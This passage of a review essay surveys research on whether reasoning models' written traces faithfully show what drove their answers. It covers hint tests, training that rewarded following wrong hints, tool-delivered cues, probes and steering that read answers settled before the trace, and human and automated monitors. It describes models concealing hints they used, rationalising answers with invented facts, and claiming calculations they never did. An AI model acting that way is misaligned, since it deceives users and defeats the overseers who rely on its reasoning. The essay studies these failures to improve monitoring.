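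Traces that omitted a hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. Many of the traces that omitted the hint gave arguments for the hinted answer. Models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

### Rewarding correct answers, then wrong ones

Chen's group suspected that the questions were too easy. If a model hardly needs its trace to answer, the trace is less likely to include what the model used. They expected training on harder problems to make the model rely more on its trace and so disclose more.

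To test this, they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, with a reward based on its answers. Disclosure at first rose by 63% relative to its starting rate on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and by 41% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, so it must have started in the teens on both. Xiong and colleagues later saw a similar early rise and stall in smaller models. We would expect this from the selection argument if mentioning a hint is mostly a side effect of writing more useful traces, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the trace mentions the hint.

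The researchers then built training environments that rewarded cheating. Each question came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by choosing that answer. It learned to choose the hinted answer on more than 99% of questions, but in most environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The trace contains a long argument for fish but no mention of the hint.

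*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result on arithmetic problems with hints that were usually reliable. As answer-only training progressed, the model followed wrong hints more often, but its traces rarely mentioned them.

These environments made disclosure especially unlikely because the model could read the answer straight from the hint and, by the end of training, had practised doing so many times. The results are good evidence that training can teach a shortcut that never appears in the trace, but weaker evidence about cheating that takes planning, such as writing code to fool a test.

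### Twelve open models and two ways of counting

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer after a text hint.

Young judged these cases in two ways. One method searched the trace for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as disclosure, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer.

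| Hint | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer in the automated grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key obtained without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| *All five* | *82.6%* | *69.7%* |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. Almost every trace referred to the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often classified the answer as not resting on the professor's opinion. A trace might start with "The professor thinks it's D, but I should check" and then give other reasons for D. A reader would know about the hint, but not how much it affected the answer. If the question is only whether the trace mentions the influence, the word search is arguably the better measure.

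Disclosure, as counted by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. The ranking can depend heavily on the counting method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the word search, at 98.9%, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's count, at 68.3%.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% in Chen's study. Young suggests that the judge used a broader definition, that the model may have changed since, and that the new hints were more explicit. One hint openly told the model to use the information. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so we can't compare rates across studies as if they depended on the model alone.

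Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model given a helpful hint can often write a valid argument for the answer, which leaves less reason to mention the hint.

Young also searched the final answers for the same telltale words. They appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, and for GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but final answers are short and leave out most of what is in a trace anyway. Either way, people who read only the answer would usually miss the hint.

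### Cues that arrive through a tool

Models that work as agents also read text the user didn't type, such as emails and notes fetched by a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built FACE-Eval to test whether the source of a cue affects disclosure.

In each scenario, the model had to take a position, for example on a county board's vote about resettling refugees. The researchers put a cue showing which side the user favoured either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, using identical text in both places. Some cues stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history. A trace counted as disclosing only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer, so a passing mention of the user's politics wasn't enough.

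All 15 open-weight models disclosed less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference.

A low disclosure rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculated

undisclosed adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

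If 50% of answers follow the preference and 20% of those disclose it, undisclosed adoption is 40% of all answers. Undisclosed adoption was higher for tools on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Some of the gap may come from answers that matched the user's preference by chance. The study left out scenarios where the model already took a firm position without a cue, but it didn't subtract these chance matches, and with two sides to choose from, there could be many. Answers matched the preference 58% of the time when the user stated it, but only 43% when the model had to infer it from a tool's result. Chance matches would therefore make up a larger share of the matches in the tool scenarios, and in those cases the model has no influence to disclose. This could be why OLMo has such a large gap, since it rarely followed cues from tools.

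Instructions didn't reliably help. Telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in undisclosed adoption for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often adopted the user's own cues without disclosing it. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

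### Contradictory answers without any hint

People rarely add misleading hints to their questions, so it would be useful to find omissions in the traces for ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did this with pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Exactly one question in each pair has the answer yes, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once.

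One pair of questions compared the locations of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the fact that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. One of those traces included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Other models used the same argument for both questions in a pair but changed the facts, for example by giving a film different release dates in the two traces.

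A single contradiction could be random, so the researchers sampled ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
- Across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
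- The question it did worse on was one where the correct answer went against that leaning.

| Model | Pairs that met all three |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

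The 0.04% is two pairs out of 4,834. Claude did slightly worse with a larger thinking budget because it declined to answer less often. It gave at least one "don't know" or similar answer on 6.5% of questions with the larger budget, compared with 27% with the smaller one. When it didn't decline, it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no.

Chen's 25% comes from the hint test, which counts only cases where something is known to have changed the answer. The 0.04% is a share of all pairs, and on most of them the model may have had no bias to disclose. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that traces are nearly always complete on natural questions.

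The models also may not have settled on an answer first and then argued for it. The wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts might lead it to the wrong answer. In that case the trace would be wrong but would still show how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possible but less likely, partly because they found signs of the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

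*Would this change your answer?* (2026) covers more varied everyday prompts and gives examples of traces that leave out important parts of a decision. It does not systematically count these omissions, so how often they happen in ordinary use remains unknown.

### Skipped proofs on Putnam problems

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts" in solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for university students. These are flawed positives in which the model takes a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it and still gets the right answer.

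One problem asks for which whole numbers n an equation has a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, but the trace contains no such examination.

To find these cases, the researchers used a language model to check each important step against eight yes-or-no questions, then reviewed the flagged responses by hand. They found shortcuts in 18.8% of Claude's correct answers without extended thinking and 4.4% with it, compared with 3.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 1.2% for DeepSeek R1. Each percentage represents 13 cases or fewer.

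The researchers think that the strongest models know these steps are illogical, because the same models call them illogical when asked in a separate conversation. That shows that a model can recognise the error when someone points to the step, but not that anything in its computation registered the error while it was writing. The finding is stronger evidence about validity, because it shows that a trace can contain a claim that the model did some work when that work appears nowhere in the trace.

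### An omission is not an unused trace

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) separates two claims about a model that switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The test establishes that the answer changed and the trace didn't mention why. Concluding that the model picked the answer first and then wrote the trace to fit it requires a further inference.

A hint can influence a model's answer through the trace without appearing in it, as Macar and colleagues found with a version of DeepSeek-R1. An early blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, instead takes the bias's absence from the traces in Turpin's experiment as showing that it reached the answer directly from the question.

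Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both routes in three small models that aren't reasoning models. They started with cases where the trace left out the hint, and then mixed questions and traces from the runs with and without it:

direct effect = p(hinted answer | hinted question, original trace) − p(hinted answer | original question, original trace)

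effect through the trace = p(hinted answer | original question, hinted trace) − p(hinted answer | original question, original trace)

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 given the original question and trace, 0.35 if the hint is added only to the question, and 0.40 if only the trace is replaced with the one from the hinted run. The hint's direct effect is then 0.25, and its effect through the trace is 0.30.

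With the professor hint, the effect through the trace was clearly above zero for every model and set of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. When the metadata contained the answer, the direct effect was generally the larger of the two. The traces evidently did affect the answers, although any trace that argues for D will push a model towards D. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing such traces with three dots. In most of the professor cases the answer stayed the same, so the hint alone was enough to produce it.

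They also argue that many omissions are due to limited space. When they sampled 16 traces per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B. This is weak support, because repeated sampling makes any occasional event more likely to appear at least once. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will, and a reader normally sees only one. For the other two models the chance stayed below 50%, and for the other two kinds of hint extra samples made little difference.

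The 2026 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes the modest claim that missing hint words alone don't prove a trace is unfaithful. That seems right. But the omission is still a problem for someone who wants to know what influenced an answer, even if the trace served as working memory.

The test also discards every case where the answer didn't change. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* finds that models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases and often didn't mention the cue in those either. If the cue had no effect, the trace omitted nothing that mattered to the answer, but a reader would still want to know if the model had considered a suspicious hint and rejected it.

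### Clues that take work to use

A model can use a hint like "the answer is D" without writing anything, so such hints show little about reasoning that needs a trace. METR made the hints harder to use. It collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers and, for each model, kept only the ones it failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one with a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

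They wrote 131 clues. Some gave the answer directly, while others had to be worked out, such as an email that described the answer as 4 more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. To find out which clues needed a trace, they asked each model to decode the clue immediately. A clue counted as needing a trace if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.

METR examined 21,272 responses in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3-235B used such clues. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and even in those the model may have solved the problem on its own.

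METR's standard was looser than Chen's, because the trace only had to show the steps. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace passes because it shows the calculation, even though its account of where the calculation came from is false. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models didn't do so reliably, even for complex clues. The near-perfect result therefore shows that hard steps appear in the trace, but it doesn't show that models disclose where those steps came from.

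This also helps explain why Chen's group found less disclosure on harder questions. The model has to do some of the work in the trace when the hint is harder to use, but a harder question leaves the hint as easy to use as before.

Even when a trace didn't mention the clue, a reader could often tell that the model had used one. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the response, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It identified about 99% even when the clue was the answer itself, probably because a trace that reaches the answer to a hard problem without solving it looks suspicious.

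There is no such giveaway when the answer is an opinion. METR expects that traces may not reveal simple behaviours such as agreeing with the user, and FACE-Eval supports this. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna judge whether answers had been tailored to the user. It rated a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the trace as well as the answer added only 1 to 2 percentage points when the cue came from the user, and nothing detectable when it came from a tool.

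METR's own result has limits too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers used a prompt that pushed models hard to use them, which may have made the traces mention clues more often. The responses without clues also came from different prompts than the responses with clues, which may have made the two sets easier to tell apart.

The larger uncertainty is that the finding depends on which clues a model can decode without a trace, and that changes as models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have needed to write out the pasta riddle, but GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder problems without a trace, so it could probably use that clue without mentioning it.

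## Looking inside the model for answers settled before the trace

The clearest sign of a post-hoc trace would be an answer the model had settled on before it began writing the trace. Arcuschin's group found hints of this in models' activations, which were biased towards yes or no before the reasoning started. Other researchers have searched activations for the answers themselves, and some have then altered the activations to see whether the answers change.

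### Probes, steering and patching

Each layer of a model produces activations for every token, often several thousand numbers at a time. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers, such as whether the model will answer yes. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

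Here x stands for the activations and w for the weights. Researchers record activations from many responses and label each with the answer the model later gave. They fit the weights on some of the responses and test the probe on the others, because a large probe can memorise its training examples. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a probe with 6.3 million parameters to predict a model's answers before it wrote any reasoning. The probe got 96% of its training examples right but less than 20% of new ones, which was close to chance.

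Many studies score probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen response that ended in yes than to a randomly chosen response that ended in no. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe's high score on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a probe predicts "1/4" from the activations at the end of the question about 16/64. The model might use that early result directly for its answer, or it might work through the fraction in the trace and copy the answer from the last line. The probe would do equally well in both cases, because the answer is 1/4 either way.

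To find out whether the information is used, researchers change the activations and watch what happens. Steering adds a vector to them:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is usually the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. Adding αv with α = 1 moves a typical "no" state to where a typical "yes" state would be. Patching instead replaces some activations with those from a different run.

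### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked when the final answer becomes predictable in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA whose questions often take several steps. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

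- A probe read the activations of all the tokens so far. It had to learn which tokens to weigh most heavily, because probes that looked at a single token did little better than chance.
- A forced early answer cut the trace short and made the model choose.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or abstained.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

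To quantify this, the researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy improved over a trace. Roughly, if the reader's accuracy rises by 75 percentage points from start to finish and the probe's by 10, the difference is 0.65. A difference near zero means the answer becomes predictable from the text about as fast as it does from inside the model.

| Model | Questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
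|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative on easy questions and genuine on hard ones. The contrast is very sharp for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning is still about half as performative on hard questions as on easy ones.

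"Performative" is also a strong word for what the researchers measured. They told the reader to abstain until the trace pointed to an answer, so it will lag behind the probe on any question the model could have answered at once, even if every line of the trace is accurate. On one question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The trace doesn't show how likely the answer already was, but that leaves open whether writing it would have stopped the model from giving a wrong answer.

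The early predictions are accurate enough to allow much shorter traces. The researchers stopped the trace once the probe's top answer passed a set probability, and used that answer. They report that this saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The trade-off between tokens and accuracy depends on the threshold. For DeepSeek-R1, a threshold of 95% on MMLU saved 68% of tokens, and a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%, both while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the text on the easy questions was therefore not needed to get the answer.

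### Backtracking and changes of answer

A model can also change its answer after the probe has detected a strong early one. One MMLU question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3, but the line is written for Python 2. The probability the probe assigned to the answer that would be right in Python 2 rose to 90%. The difference between the versions came up at step 38 of DeepSeek-R1's trace, and both the trace and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Stopping the trace at 90% would have given the wrong prediction.

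Boppana and colleagues looked for this pattern more widely by labelling steps where a trace backtracks, reconsiders or has an "aha" moment. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, the probe's probability stayed at 90% or more throughout. The labelled steps made up 2.0% of these traces and 4.5% of the other 307. The second rate is only a little more than double the first, although the abstract describes such steps as occurring "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts.

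It is even less clear whether reconsiderations come before or after the internal change. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as at other times, which suggests that the text followed an internal change. The pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the text tended to come before the shift, as if writing "wait" had helped cause it. The results also depended heavily on the window size. Words like "wait" are therefore some evidence that the answer was uncertain, but they don't reliably mark when it changed.

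### Decisions that a probe can read in advance

Two studies tested how well a model's decision can be predicted from its activations before the first token of the trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply directly. They trained simple probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Before any reasoning, the probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

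The score then dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction before the trace matched the prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. This is a strong early leaning, but the decision could still change in a sizeable minority of cases.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did something similar with yes-or-no questions in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They used five instruction-following models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of which were reasoning models. They also edited the traces of correct responses in two ways, replacing the trace with an ellipsis or with a slightly altered version that pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

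| Task | AUC before the trace | Answer changed: trace removed | Answer changed: misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports claims | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues call the early answers "pre-committed", which is too strong because the first row shows that a trace can still overturn them. One of the anachronism questions has a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. The models hardly needed a trace for questions like this, and the probes predicted their answers almost perfectly. Yet a misleading trace overturned the correct answer more than half the time in every model. The researchers accept this and describe the answers as formed early but still open to change.

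*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that an open model's answer was settled before the trace and stayed the same even when the trace contained sound reasoning against it.

### Pushing the decision

Both groups then steered. Esakkiraja's group took the average difference between the activations before tool calls and before direct replies, and added multiples of it to push the model one way or the other. They summarise the share of decisions that flipped as 7% to 79%, depending on the model and the requests. These are the results for the strongest pushes, with 100 requests in each cell:

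| Model | Requests | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. The direction the probe picks out is evidently related to calling tools.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model decides before it reasons. At its strongest, the steering added 12 times the average difference between the two kinds of state, or 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. At 4 times the difference, still far more than should be needed to turn one typical state into the other, steering flipped only 3% to 16% of decisions in the settings where the researchers tried it. They also kept adding the vector while the model wrote its trace and made its choice. A flip therefore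 shows that continuous steering in this direction can change the decision, but not that the state before the first token had fixed it.

Cox and colleagues also steered throughout the response, and they acknowledge that this may have partly affected the answer tokens directly. In their models, steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering equally hard in a random direction. But random steering still flipped up to about half of the answers, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

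### Reasons for an answer the model was pushed into

In one steering example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes in its trace that it can't play music and tells the user so. Under steering, it notes the same problem in its trace, but then suggests that the user may want the song played through the volume tool and sets the volume to 100.

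Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models sort the changes in the traces into six types. On When2Call, the two models agreed on the type in 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the trace contained an invented fact, setting or user wish that justified the call. In the other 5, the trace mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it. When steering prevented a call, the traces more often became long and hesitant. For example, when asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model considered whether the city needed a state after it, then asked the user for more details.

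The researchers read this as rationalisation, in which the model decides first and then writes reasons for its decision. The traces fit another explanation equally well. Steering may have made the model more likely to write that the volume tool could play a song, and that sentence may then have led to the tool call. To tell these explanations apart, someone could paste the steered trace into an unsteered model. If the model still sets the volume to 100, the trace was enough to produce the tool call without steering.

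Cox and colleagues try to rule out the second reading with cases where the trace stays correct and only the conclusion changes. One steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest." The reasoning in the trace can't have led to that answer, though steering on the answer tokens might have. In other cases, the model made up a premise to fit the answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The researchers take these made-up premises as a sign that steering left the ability to reason intact. But in their own check on the judge, it put 108 of 200 flipped responses in a category where the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them, which suggests otherwise for many responses.

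They also tried one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Except on anachronisms, the probes did considerably worse than on the other models, and steering had almost no effect beyond that of random pushes. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace. That may be right, but the model's design could also explain the results. GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its parts, a design called mixture of experts, and Esakkiraja's group left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

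### Three calculations inside Claude

A more detailed method is to break a model's activations into features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable concept, and trace a calculation by mapping which features raise or lower the activity of others. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier, non-reasoning model. They give three contrasting cases.

In the first case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The map shows the model computing the square root of 64, as its trace indicates. When the researchers changed the answer suggested in the prompt, the model still got 8 for this step.

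The second problem involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the map shows no sign of a real calculation. The result appears to be a guess. However, the method misses some of what happens inside the model, so the model may have done a calculation that the map doesn't show.

In the third case, the researchers gave the model the same cosine but added that the user had worked out the whole problem and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The map shows the model taking the user's 4, dividing it by 5 and writing 0.8 for the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, or for dividing by 5, moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the trace ended with that answer instead.

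This last case is the best available demonstration of reasoning that starts from the answer, because the evidence covers the intermediate steps. The written 0.8 may still have produced the final 4, since 5 × 0.8 = 4. A model can settle on a target early and then use its trace to reach it. These cases are hand-picked, and the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find. Their maps also don't explain why the model turned to the user's answer.

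A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Chen, Plaat and van Stein used it on two older models in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* They patched features from runs whose prompts contained worked solutions into runs whose prompts did not. This raised the probability of the correct answer to grade-school problems in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but not reliably in one with 70 million. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any steps, so the result mostly concerns the effect of worked solutions in the prompt and reveals little about traces.

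### What a probe may be reading

A probe that predicts the answer may be detecting something correlated with it. In the tool-use study, BFCL mixes requests that an available tool can handle with requests that none can. A probe could score well by detecting whether a tool fits the request, which is information about the prompt, not yet a decision. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) raises a similar worry about probes that stop a trace early. The competition problems in a popular test set were public before developers trained the models, so a probe may partly detect memorised answers. It could also detect questions that have an obvious guess, or easy questions, where the correct answer is a safe prediction.

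Han and colleagues tested another possibility, that a probe in the middle of a trace detects the word the model is about to write. In their artificial puzzles, called DecisionDepth, a model weighs several candidates by name. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, compared with 23% by chance. A probe of the same kind identified the eventual answer only 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. The probe still couldn't identify the answer sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in the conclusion, but one token before, it was right 86% of the time.

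They then patched the activations from just before one candidate's name into the position just before another's. The model named the candidate the activations came from 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. So even activations that control the text may have little effect on the decision.

That explanation doesn't cover every case. Han and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU, and the probe for the final answer did much better than the probe for the next option mentioned, even before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe for the final answer predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11% of the time. So its accuracy came at least partly from tracking what this model would answer, not just from identifying correct answers or easy questions. Tempting wrong answers could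 still explain some of those matches.

### A test that changes what it measures

Patching and steering have their own problem, which Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, examined at Brown University. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in small written steps, such as

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

and then changed one digit, so that the second step began "611 + 30". If the model uses what is written there, it should continue with 641. Across the five steps they tested, the model followed the altered number 39% of the time on average. For the second addition it did so only 21% of the time. By the usual logic, that step looks mostly decorative.

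When Kang and colleagues patched the altered number into the model's middle layers instead of editing the text, the model mostly followed it. Patching earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place. They suspected that the early layers detect the mismatch and that the model then draws on other tokens instead.

To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns, meaning how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, on 20 unaltered problems. They then forced the model to use those patterns on the altered problems, and it followed the wrong number 73% of the time. When the forced patterns came from altered problems instead, it did so only 15% of the time, so forcing a pattern can't by itself explain the increase.

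This is a serious problem for anyone who edits traces, because the same step looks unimportant at 21% and essential at 73%. The higher figure probably better reflects how the model treats the step when nothing is wrong with it, though forced attention isn't natural either. The effect was weaker for most other steps, and the task is narrow.

The model's behaviour after an edit was also mixed. The researchers let it continue freely and read 60 of the responses. In 73% it openly corrected the mistake, and in 13% it reasoned with the wrong number but gave the right sum. In another 10% it worked the mistake into a valid calculation without acknowledging it. For example, after an edit to the first step of 252 + 175, it continued with 252 + 500 − 325, which equals the correct sum, 427.

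### Difficulty for the model

Whichever tool researchers use, early answers are easiest to find on questions the model could answer without a trace. In Cox's study, the probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where traces helped most. One model's accuracy on it rose from 65% without a trace to 90% with one. On the DecisionDepth puzzles, Han's probe found no sign of the answer before the trace, although Qwen3.5-4B solved 99% of them with written reasoning.

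How early an answer can be read from inside a model depends on how difficult the question is for that model. Boppana and colleagues repeated their MMLU test on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attempts to read the answer at the start of the trace were near chance, and it became readable mainly in the second half. In the full 671-billion-parameter R1, the answer was readable almost at once. Results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters fell in between and hardly differed from one another.

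Scalena and colleagues found that the point at which a forced answer settles depends more on the model family than on the task, which seems to conflict with Boppana's results. But they excluded every problem that the model got right without a trace, which removes the easy questions behind most of Boppana's contrast. On the remaining problems, writing habits may well matter more, since some models go on checking for much longer than others. The settling point can also be detected from the model's activations. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems could usually detect it in logic puzzles and science questions, although in some settings it fired too early in about a fifth of cases.

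A stronger model will find more questions easy, so probes should be able to read its answers earlier in the trace on questions that DeepSeek-R1 had to reason through. Outsiders can't check this on the leading closed models, because probes need access to the activations. Even on a hard problem, not every line of a trace is necessary. Kang and colleagues expect to find post-hoc steps in difficult problems too, because each step, such as 511 + 30, is usually easy.

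## What people and automated readers learn from traces

Most people who read a trace have only its text, or in many products a summary of it, and can't probe or edit the model's activations. Automated monitors also work from text. Taylor and colleagues note that companies now commonly have one language model review another's actions, trace, or both. Researchers have to test these readers as well as the traces, because a trace with gaps may still improve a reader's judgements, and a reader may misunderstand an accurate one.

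### People who can't check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether traces help people decide when to believe a model. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

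The researchers divided the participants at random into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, another model's after-the-fact argument for the answer, or a set of arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
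| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

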